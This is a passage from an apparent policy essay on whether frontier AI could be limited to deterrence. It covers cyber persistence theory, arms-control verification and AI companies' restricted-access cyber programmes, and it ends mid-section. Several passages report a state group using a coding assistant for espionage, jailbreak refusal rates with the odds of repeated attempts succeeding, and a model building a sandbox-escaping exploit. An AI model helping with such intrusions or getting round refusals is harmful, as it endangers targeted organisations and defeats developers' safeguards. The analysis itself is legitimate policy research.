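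Intelligence agencies do most of their work in peacetime, so AI that helped them would be useful every day. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a closed meeting, from technological secrets, such as a trick used in a weapon's design. An AI system might infer a social secret from patterns in how people behave. It might work out a technological secret independently, as outside researchers did in the 1970s when they invented a form of encryption that British intelligence had kept hidden for years. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, worries that enemies could find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate.

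Most of this is still a forecast. Pruet and colleagues say that AI can now predict world events about as accurately as experts can, but predicting the answers to public questions is easier to test than uncovering secrets, and agencies rarely publish their results. If AI does prove good at intelligence, it will be hard to reserve for emergencies. An analyst recognises unusual troop movements because she has watched the usual ones for years, and an AI system that a government switched on only in a crisis would have missed those years of routine movements.

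### Military planning and targeting

Outsiders have documented some of the ways armed forces have used AI in recent wars. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The same year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven, a system for analysing battlefield data, could match the targeting performance of a 2003 Iraq War headquarters with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

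These reports show that AI lets a small staff process many targets quickly, but not that the strikes hit the right people or helped to win a war. Both concern systems older than the current frontier models. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. His claim is bolder than the earlier reports, but he is not a neutral judge. His statement is still good evidence of what a senior Chinese official wants his government to believe, and a government that believes AI wins battles will prepare to use it.

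Much of that preparation takes place in peacetime, when staffs can use AI to plan supply routes, test war plans and train officers. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the advantage of better AI might sometimes come in jumps. Some military plans contain a trap, an attractive move whose flaw appears only several decisions later. A staff will avoid the trap if its AI can look far enough ahead, but may fall into it if the AI is even one step short. The argument is theoretical, but it gives planners a reason to want the better system even when its lead is small.

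Several of the officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that how well a military adopts AI matters more than how good the AI is. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a force that has the technology but hasn't absorbed it to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A military can't absorb an AI system without letting its officers use it.

### Cyber operations and persistence

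Three American scholars, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, developed cyber persistence theory to explain why states use their cyber capabilities constantly. The theory starts from the fact that the same networks connect almost everyone. According to an Institute for Defense Analyses paper, this keeps states in constant contact, whereas armies meet only now and then. SMA's *How strategy must align* (2023), a presentation of the theory, adds that digital technology keeps changing, is open to almost anyone and always contains weaknesses. There is therefore always another flaw to find, and a state that waits lets its rivals find it first and choose whether to repair or exploit it.

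On this theory, small operations can add up to a strategic gain even though none is serious enough to provoke a war. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, describes how North Korea stole money online to pay for the weapons programmes that sanctions were meant to stop, and how China took designs from American defence companies. It argues that security in cyberspace comes from acting all the time, whereas nuclear security comes from nobody using the weapons.

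They also describe what may be the closest thing to a test of holding cyber capability for deterrence. For at least a decade, they write, the United States focused on building sophisticated tools for retaliation, and in 2015 the Pentagon called its policy a "doctrine of restraint". Meanwhile, its rivals kept running operations, learned from them and improved. In 2018 the United States switched to what it calls persistent engagement, in which its cyber forces disrupt hackers abroad before they can attack.

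This was a flawed test of restraint, because the United States had held back only some of its capability. It had spied on foreign networks for years and used the Stuxnet malware to damage Iran's nuclear programme. The three scholars also favour the new policy, so they have an interest in describing the old one as a failure. Even so, American restraint did not persuade its rivals to hold back.

Cyber weapons also deter poorly, because a rival who learns of a software flaw can repair it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) therefore concludes that cyber operations against an enemy's nuclear command systems are "best used rather than threatened". The same logic applies to any attack that relies on a hidden flaw.

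A secret stock of flaws also loses value if its owner never uses it. Someone else may find the same flaw, and according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, governments can almost never be sure that such a capability is theirs alone. If others discover and repair one flaw in five each year, only about a third of a stock will still work after five years. AI may speed up this loss. According to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote their summary of recent events.) A government that had been saving some of those flaws for a war would have good reason to use them before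 someone fixed them.

### The critics of persistence

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, thinks scholars exaggerate how quickly a revealed flaw becomes useless. In *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* (2023), he cites RAND researchers who examined 5.2 million attempts to exploit software. Two-thirds of the exploits used flaws at least five years old. Nearly a year after the discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, about a quarter of downloads of that software still contained it. A state could therefore reveal a flaw in a crisis and still have weeks to threaten its rival with it. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a state could also sacrifice one tactic to convince its opponent that it has others.

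Healey is persuasive about crises, but a standing deterrent is harder to sustain this way because it has to last for years and threaten things that the rival values highly and usually defends best. Healey accepts that a revealed flaw loses its usefulness fastest against a single well-defended target. His figures also predate AI systems that find and help repair flaws in large numbers.

Critics also question whether constant operations make anyone safer. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, September 2026) found no obvious fall in attacks on the United States after eight years of the policy. The three scholars had expected rivals to learn each other's limits through repeated clashes and settle into a stable pattern. Healey and Snyder doubt this will happen, because each side regards its own operations as acceptable and the other's as treachery.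 They argue that political pressure has worked better. After the Obama administration made Chinese theft of commercial secrets a major issue between the two governments, China sharply reduced the theft for a time.

Healey and Snyder's criticism weakens the case against confinement less than it might seem to. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett claim that states gain from constant cyber operations and that more such operations will eventually bring stability. Healey and Snyder attack the second claim but largely accept the first, describing the main powers as used to easy gains at little apparent risk. If they are right, constant cyber operations make the world more dangerous, and states will continue them anyway.

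The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that cyber operations have not been particularly effective at decisively achieving what governments wanted from them. That is a fair criticism of using hacking to force a rival to change its policy, but it matters less for theft, since a spy who copies a design already has what he wanted. It is also hard to prove that cyber threats have never deterred an attack. Another War on the Rocks article notes that observers almost never see deterrence succeed, because a rival who does nothing may never have planned to attack.

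AI has already been used in this kind of competition. Dodge and Hochberg also recount Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 companies and government bodies. The group needed no special weapon, only a coding tool that Anthropic sells to programmers. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four of the break-ins succeeded.

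### How a reserve goes stale

A state that kept its best AI idle might no longer have the best AI after a few years, partly because it would lose private investment. Pruet and colleagues put private investment in AI in the United States at more than $100 billion in 2024, and say that the largest American computing companies were spending several times that on infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Investors put up these sums because they expect customers. A government that kept frontier AI off the market would have to provide much of the money itself, or accept slower progress than a rival whose companies were free to sell. It would not need to replace the spending that goes to serving commercial users.

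Use also produces data. When millions of people give a model real work, its developers learn where it fails and apply some of what they learn to the next model. Testers can imitate part of this, but they won't think of everything customers try. Hackers also learn from use, and persistence theory holds that this is how America's rivals improved so quickly during the years when the United States showed restraint.

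Using AI in peacetime also gives people experience of working with it. Firms often need years to reorganise their work around AI, which helps to explain why McKinsey's respondents report personal gains long before they see profits. An army that first used its best system on the day war broke out would face the same problem with much less time to solve it.

Nuclear forces are a partial counterexample to this argument. A state can keep a nuclear deterrent working without using it in war by sending submarines on patrol and testing warheads in simulation. It could do something similar with AI by running exercises and paying a protected team to keep building new models. This might preserve much of the operating experience, but it would preserve less of the data and none of the revenue, and the cost would rise as long as the technology kept improving. An aging warhead can still destroy a city even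 if a rival has a better one, but an AI system built to find software flaws may be almost worthless once a rival has used a better system to find and fix them.

### Dangerous skills that are cheap to give up

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that arms control for AI is a category error, because AI is a broadly useful, general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. This is a strong argument against rationing AI as a whole, but a much weaker one against giving up particular uses. Chemistry is a general-purpose science too, and almost every state has agreed to give up chemical weapons.

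Most of AI's economic value does not depend on its most dangerous skills. McKinsey's respondents most often reported savings in supply chains, manufacturing, and service operations such as customer service, and extra revenue in marketing and sales. None of this requires a model that can design a pathogen or shut down a foreign power station. In the inequality *p* × *c* > *g*, the gain *g* from a forbidden use may therefore be small even though the gain from AI in general is large. If a state gains 1 by breaking a rule and loses 50 if caught, rivals need only slightly more than a 2 percent chance of catching it to deter it.

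Building a model that has only the harmless skills may be harder. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks all at once, though they also allow for "spiky" AI that is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A state could still decline to use a skill that its models have, just as AI companies already limit who can use their models' strongest cyber abilities. The ability to engineer pathogens is probably the easiest to forgo, since pathogens have little value in peacetime competition and could spread back to the country that released them.

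Cyber skills are the hardest case because how much a state loses through restraint depends heavily on which uses it gives up. Shutting down a rival's hospitals in peacetime would gain a government little and might start a war, so it would lose almost nothing by promising not to. Secretly gaining access to a rival's power grid in preparation for a future war is more tempting. A government that stopped looking for flaws in foreign software would lose much of its ability to spy and some of its ability to warn its own companies about weaknesses in the products they use.

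## Telling permitted from forbidden uses of a dual-use technology

A government that promised to stay out of its rivals' power grids would still look for flaws in the software that runs power grids, to protect its own. From outside, this permitted work would look much like the forbidden work. A promise of restraint won't reassure other governments unless they have some chance of noticing when it is broken. Governments have faced this problem before with ships, rockets, uranium and pathogens, and have solved it only in some cases.

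### From offensive arms to dual-use technology

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether a country can arm itself without frightening its neighbours depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful country can build bunkers along its border without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by buying offensive weapons. Governments can also agree to ban the weapons that invaders need. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and the two kinds of weapon can't be told apart, because every country then has reason to arm, and even those arming for defence look like a threat.

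A weapon that looks defensive can also support an attack. Jervis pointed out that Egypt depended on anti-aircraft missiles when it attacked Israel in 1973, because they protected its advancing army from Israeli aircraft.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) adapt Jervis's idea to technologies that civilians also use. They ask how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, in order to explain why governments have limited some dual-use weapons by treaty but not others. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so being dual-use can't by itself explain the difference.

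### Detection and disclosure

In their framework, distinguishability depends on four attributes. The first is the technology's physical features. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a microbe looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. The second is how people develop and build the technology, since separate production lines for military and civilian versions help others tell them apart. The third is doctrine and deployment, because armed forces often keep their equipment in different places from civilians and operate it differently. The fourth is the speed of conversion, because a slow change, such as a factory taking a year to switch from tractors to tanks, gives others time to notice.

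The framework's other variable is integration, or how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Its two attributes are pervasiveness (the range of tasks the technology performs) and marginal cost, since a technology that is cheap to build and use tends to spread. Conventional explosives score high because armies use them in many weapons and companies use them in mines and quarries. Nuclear technology scores low because it is expensive and has few uses besides generating electricity and arming warheads.

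Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because a government has to look more closely to catch a cheat when forbidden and permitted activities look alike. If the technology is also highly integrated, looking closely creates a disclosure problem, because it reveals things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Inspectors who check that a drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how the host builds its reconnaissance drones, which factories to bomb in a war and how a local company makes better batteries.

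Both problems affect how much governments must reveal to make *p*, the chance of catching a breach, high enough to deter cheating. If satellites are enough, a treaty exposes no secrets, but if it takes inspectors inside the factories, each government has to decide whether the other side's restraint is worth what the inspectors will learn.

Vaynman and Volpe derive four predictions from this, shown here with an example of each.

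| | Used for few things | Used for many things |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for a treaty (long-range rockets since 1970) | Modest prospects, with few or restricted inspections (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities (nuclear energy) | A "dead zone" in which treaties fail (cyber weapons) |

### What the record of 24 technologies shows

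To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe examined every technology that, by their definition, states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since the industrial revolution. They count 24, from airships to torpedoes, and divide them into 29 episodes because some changed character over time. For each episode, they scored the two variables and then used treaties, histories of failed negotiations and declassified records to see what had hindered the negotiators.

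Governments reached agreements in both of the most favourable cases, long-range rockets since 1970 and satellites before 1970. In the dead zone, they reached an agreement on biotechnology since 1953 but none on cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles or space technology since 1970. Of the six technologies that were hard to distinguish but had few uses, three produced agreements (chemical weapons, early biological weapons and nuclear technology) and three did not (early firearms, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles).

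The remaining sixteen episodes mostly concern conventional arms, which are easy to recognise but widely used. Governments often limited these arms, in eight cases without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, left each power to watch the others' shipyards. Cruisers were easy to recognise but hard to weigh, and several Italian and Japanese ones exceeded the agreed 10,000 tons.

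The pattern supports the framework, though less firmly than 29 episodes might suggest. Only seven of them fall in the best and worst groups, where the predictions are sharpest. One of the five dead-zone technologies is the motor vehicle, which few governments would have wanted to limit even if they could have checked compliance. A prediction of "modest" prospects is also hard to refute. Vaynman and Volpe count both a failed missile freeze in 1964 and the successful Chemical Weapons Convention as support for the same prediction. When they scored the technologies, they also knew how each negotiation had ended, although they published their scoring rules.

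### Rockets and satellites

Long-range rockets are the best evidence that a treaty can become possible when military and civilian uses become easier to tell apart. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their missile and bomber forces. American intelligence had reported in 1962 that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Soviets could have used the programme as cover for building missiles. The United States therefore wanted both countries to declare their space-rocket factories, announce every launch and let inspectors see each rocket before it flew. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had private doubts, because some inspections might have revealed how American warheads got past defences.

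By the early 1970s, the designs of missiles and space rockets had diverged. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers put them in hardened underground silos and later on mobile launchers. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier loads, and they stood on open pads at well-known sites while crews fuelled them and waited for good weather. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union on missile limits in 1972 and 1979. Each side used its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

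Vaynman and Volpe argue that the dual-use problem did not disappear because of better satellites, though satellites had improved in the meantime. They cite an American intelligence estimate from 1971, in which analysts could easily tell the two Soviet programmes apart and attributed this to the rockets themselves. The estimate is good evidence that one obstacle to a treaty had gone, but it doesn't show that this obstacle alone had blocked one. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so it had reason to reject a freeze whatever inspectors might have seen.

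Space technology, by contrast, became harder to sort into peaceful and military uses. Each early satellite did one job, and observers could often identify it from the satellite's orbit and radio signals. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. Spacecraft then became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one without revealing more than they wanted to.

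### Uranium enrichment

Nuclear energy ought to be a very hard case, because the same plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Fuel is much closer to bomb material than it looks from these percentages. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for every useful one, and a plant that makes 4.5 percent fuel has already removed nearly 120 of them.

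Engineers measure the effort in separative work. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *w*, the work is

*P* V(*p*) + *W* V(*w*) − *F* V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 units of enrichment work if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. About 147 of those units, or three-quarters, go into reaching 4.5 percent, a level used in reactor fuel. A country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any rule.

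Governments nevertheless found a way to regulate enrichment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium if inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check where the material goes. The inspectors weigh and measure it, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal higher enrichment than declared. Because uranium is a physical substance, they can detect missing material by checking the accounts, without needing to know what the government intends.

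According to Vaynman and Volpe, countries accepted such intrusive checks because nuclear technology has few other uses. An inspector who measures fuel learns little about the host's tanks or submarines. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they didn't object on wider military grounds. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

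Another reason is that many of the inspected countries were under pressure to join the treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them to. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their own civilian plants to inspection. With AI, the countries that most need inspecting would be the United States and China, and nobody is in a position to press them.

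Inspections have also failed to detect enrichment, or detected it without stopping it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued enrichment, largely at places it had not declared. In 2021, inspectors confirmed that Iran had begun enriching to 60 percent, far above what power reactors need, but Iran carried on for years. Even when *p* is close to one, a state may continue if it thinks it can bear the cost *c*.

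### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that they cannot justify for peaceful or protective purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Because the convention relies on purpose rather than a list of banned germs, it covers germs that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. But anyone who checks compliance has to judge what the laboratory is for, and the convention has only a small support office and no standing body to do the checking.

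Negotiators left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. As Vaynman and Volpe explain, American officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use, had decided to give up their own and assumed that Moscow would gain little by cheating. They were relying on a small *g* to make up for a small *p*. But they had estimated *g* from their own point of view, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme. Anthrax that escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A rival may likewise be unwilling to forgo AI that can engineer pathogens, even if that seems the easiest AI skill to give up.

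The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines its ban by purpose, so it allows chlorine for treating water but not for filling shells. Unlike the biological treaty, it has lists of chemicals, thresholds above which states must declare the plants that handle them, and an organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors to civilian factories. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, but they could not guarantee that members had declared everything. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

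Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemistry identical scores. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are rarely used as weapons but common throughout the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the different arms control outcomes to the state of the two industries. By the 1990s chemical companies were used to government inspectors and had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, so governments could persuade them to accept the chemical weapons treaty. Biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries, and they fought later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

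That explanation is plausible, but it depends on how much there was to steal, which the framework's two scores do not measure. Frontier AI resembles biotechnology in this respect, because its developers have valuable training methods and model weights to protect.

### Where AI becomes easier to tell apart

Confining AI to deterrence would require a finer distinction than any of these treaties does. Observers would have to tell military from civilian use, and then tell deterrence from espionage, sabotage and war planning, even though the same armed force might do all four on the same computers.

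*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written while Hickey was at OpenAI, examines how far observers could tell civilian from military uses of AI. (GPT stands for general-purpose technology.) He argues that this distinction is more useful for AI than Jervis's distinction between offence and defence, because it makes little sense to call a chip or a body of text offensive or defensive. He then follows a model through four stages.

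The inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Hickey rates data low for distinguishability and algorithms very low, since the same text and methods serve any purpose. Compute rates slightly higher because large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of power. But an observer who knows that a country is training a large model still doesn't know whom it is for. The data used for fine-tuning, the cheaper training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, would be more revealing. For example, a model fine-tuned on satellite pictures of missile launchers is probably meant for military use.

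As models improve, it becomes harder to separate permitted from forbidden uses by what a model can do. Long-term planning helps a company as much as it helps military planners. Even developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and armed forces test theirs in secret.

Permitted and forbidden uses are easier to tell apart once someone builds the model into a system for a particular task. Hickey rates distinguishability as medium for software and high for hardware, since military equipment is specialised and visible. His example is Aegis, the American ship-based missile defence, which could stop shorter-range missiles but would have done little against Russia's long-range ones. The United States could therefore deploy it against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia. A more general AI might make such a system's purpose harder to recognise, though the interceptors would still limit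 what the system could do.

The final stage is deployment, which covers who uses the system and under what rules. Hickey suggests a rough measure. If civilian models improve by *x* percent and military capability improves by *y* percent as a result, a ratio *y*/*x* close to one means the two are hard to separate. In 2024 he thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work. That judgement is now out of date for cyber operations, where state hackers have since used a commercial coding tool to do most of the work of breaking into companies.

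Hickey concludes that states would find it easier to limit weapons platforms than to limit models. This is reasonable advice for arms control, but it is less useful for confining AI to deterrence. Observers can see AI's use most clearly when it controls military hardware, and much of ordinary competition, including espionage, research and trade, doesn't involve AI controlling such hardware.

### Four examples

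Applying both frameworks to four concrete objects gives the following picture.

| Object | Can outsiders tell its use? | How widely is it used? | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Rarely | Very widely | The building, but not the work |
| Weights file | Hardly ever | Very widely | Almost nothing |
| Hosted model | Rarely, though its operator sometimes can | Very widely | The service, but not the requests |
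| Armed drone | Often if large, seldom if small | Widely | The weapon, but not who chose the target |

A training cluster is a data centre with thousands of linked chips. It is hard to hide, but its operators can switch from a drug-discovery model to a code-breaking one by loading a different program. Of Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes, only deployment is likely to help distinguish permitted from forbidden uses, for instance if the cluster is on a military base. Inspectors allowed inside might also see customers' data and the company's next model.

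An AI model's weights file is even harder to monitor. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Inspecting the file doesn't show who will run it or why, and fine-tuning can change the model's abilities at little cost. Inspection also carries the most severe disclosure risk, because an inspector who copies the file can run the model.

A hosted model runs on its operator's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The operator may see their requests if the contract allows it, but a foreign government sees none of them. Even the operator may not be able to tell whether someone who asks for flaws in a program means to repair or exploit them.

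A large drone with missiles under its wings is easy to identify as a weapon. But Vaynman and Volpe put drones since 2006 in the dead zone, because small military models often look the same as commercial ones. A soldier can attach a grenade to a hobbyist's quadcopter in minutes. Hickey's high rating for hardware therefore fits big, purpose-built weapons better than cheap ones. If a rule forbade software from choosing targets, a witness to a strike could not tell whether anyone had broken it.

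### Rules about conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states that cannot limit a technology may do better to limit behaviour and watch for its effects. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, so nobody had to inspect factories. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

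A deterrence-only role is a rule about conduct, so regulating conduct suits it better than limiting chips or models would. Such rules work best when the effects are conspicuous, so they could cover sabotage much more easily than espionage. If a rival's hackers shut down a city's electricity, people will notice, although investigators may need time to establish who did it. If the hackers only copy plans or quietly keep their access to the grid for later, there may be no effect to observe.

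### How far the findings reach AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) also conclude that attempts to control AI by international agreement will face insurmountable challenges. Their data do not establish this, because they excluded technologies that improve other equipment but cannot themselves be weapons or carry them. This rule removed electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, and it would also exclude AI as a whole.

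In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe show how they would have scored a dozen of the technologies they excluded. They rate nearly all of them as hard to distinguish and widely used. Adding them would have filled the dead zone with technologies that no arms treaty limits and made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe don't count this as support, because governments had little reason to want limits on technologies such as electricity. This is scrupulous, but it also means their data contain no test of what happens when governments do want to limit such a technology.

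Their pessimism about AI thus extends the theory. The pessimism may still be right, since the problems of detection and disclosure don't depend on whether a technology counts as a weapon. Cyber weapons are the closest case in the data, and governments have reached no arms control agreement on them. But training a frontier model requires large buildings, which malware doesn't need, so at least part of AI is easier to observe.

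The appendix also goes too far in saying that there have been no international agreements to limit the excluded technologies. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 export-control agreement, covers both computers and semiconductors. But these arrangements are a poor precedent for confinement, because they keep a technology from outsiders and leave members free to use it as they like.

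### Making military AI look different

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House. In one chapter, Vaynman and Volpe return to AI, discussing both current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work. They still place AI in the dead zone. They reject an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for general models because its inspectors would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the armed forces use the models.

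Their new contribution is to treat AI mainly as something that changes other weapons, and to ask whether it will make those weapons easier or harder to recognise. They expect that, without intervention, AI will make them harder to recognise. Software could turn a fleet of farm drones into a reconnaissance force within hours. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a self-steering ship with hidden missile launchers might pass for an ordinary cargo ship. AI could thus undermine the distinction that made naval treaties possible.

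They think governments could prevent this through deliberate choices. Military AI could run on special chips and isolated networks, carry a digital watermark and record its reasoning in a form that people can audit. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and withhold military AI from countries that ignored them. Companies might join out of self-interest. According to the chapter in Kreps and colleagues, American chemical firms stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets that the Chemical Weapons Convention regulated.

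A watermark can identify a system as military, but its absence does not show that a system is civilian, because a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. To catch such a government, inspectors would have to search ordinary data centres for unmarked military systems, which brings back the problems of detection and disclosure. The history of rockets is only mildly encouraging, because the superpowers built silos to protect their missiles, and easier verification was a side effect. Armed forces have their own reasons to put AI on separate networks, chiefly secrecy, but they also have good reason to use the same models as everyone else, which are cheaper and improve quickly.

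The cartel Vaynman and Volpe describe requires that any secret lead be brief and bring only a limited advantage, and that the first state to reach AGI not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. No government can be sure in advance that these conditions will hold, and one that expected a decisive lead would have a strong reason to keep its best systems unmarked.

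## Limits that AI companies set on who may use a model and for what

Even without a treaty, AI companies already limit access to some abilities and forbid certain uses in their contracts and licences. These limits are the closest thing in practice to dividing AI up and withholding part of it. So far they have restrained ordinary customers much more than governments.

### Who gets the strongest cyber models

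In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but according to Willison (2026), Anthropic thought it was so good at finding software flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The company gave it to a limited group under a programme called Project Glasswing. TechInformed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They may use the model to look for flaws and for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

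Since June, Anthropic has also sold a more widely available line, Claude Fable, with safeguards against dangerous requests, while keeping its Mythos models restricted. Anthropic loses less money by restricting Mythos because it can still sell Fable to ordinary customers.

OpenAI divides up the abilities of a single model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one OpenAI test, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file.

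OpenAI doesn't give ordinary customers Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI plans to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI's conditions depend largely on whose systems are being tested. Under the June 2026 terms of its Trusted Access programme, OpenAI lets customers test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to share or sell their access. It also prohibits stealing data, making malware and destructive testing. Security firms can't pass their access on to clients, and OpenAI may require identity checks, an agreed scope, logging and human oversight. Individuals, businesses and governments can apply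 for Daybreak Blue.

A request alone may not reveal its purpose, so it is sensible to base the limit on who owns the target. But OpenAI has to know who the owner is, and it will often have to rely on the customer's word.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on training the model to refuse. In the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also filters requests and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts, which lets it notice someone who keeps trying.

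### How fixing flaws first could deter

Both programmes rest on the hope that defenders will repair flaws before attackers can use them. This would be deterrence by denial, and it would work by reducing *g*, the gain from a forbidden use. Suppose that an attack is worth *v* if it succeeds, has a chance *s* of succeeding and costs *k* to mount. The attacker's expected gain before any punishment is

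*g* = *s* × *v* − *k*.

Better defences allow a weaker threat of punishment to deter an attacker. For example, if an attack costs 10 and has a 50 percent chance of a success worth 100, the attacker's expected gain is 40. With a penalty of 50, rivals would need more than an 80 percent chance of catching him to deter him. If repairs cut his chance of success to 15 percent, his expected gain falls to 5 and rivals need only more than a 10 percent chance of catching him.

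But AI also makes attacks cheaper. If the cost in this example drops from 10 to 1, the expected gain rises from 5 to 14, and rivals need more than a 28 percent chance of catching the attacker. An attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no cost may continue even if nearly all attempts fail.

Early results show defenders finding flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and on which much of the internet depends. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security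 firms, checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62 percent.

Repairs in open-source software were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The count was early, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it probably missed some unannounced repairs. Companies fixing their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

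These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tools it is describing. They are decent evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws, but they don't show that anyone has been deterred. Anthropic's publicity may make deterrence more likely, because foreign intelligence agencies learn from it that defenders are searching the most important software, but not which of the flaws the agencies keep secret will survive.

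### One skill for repair and attack

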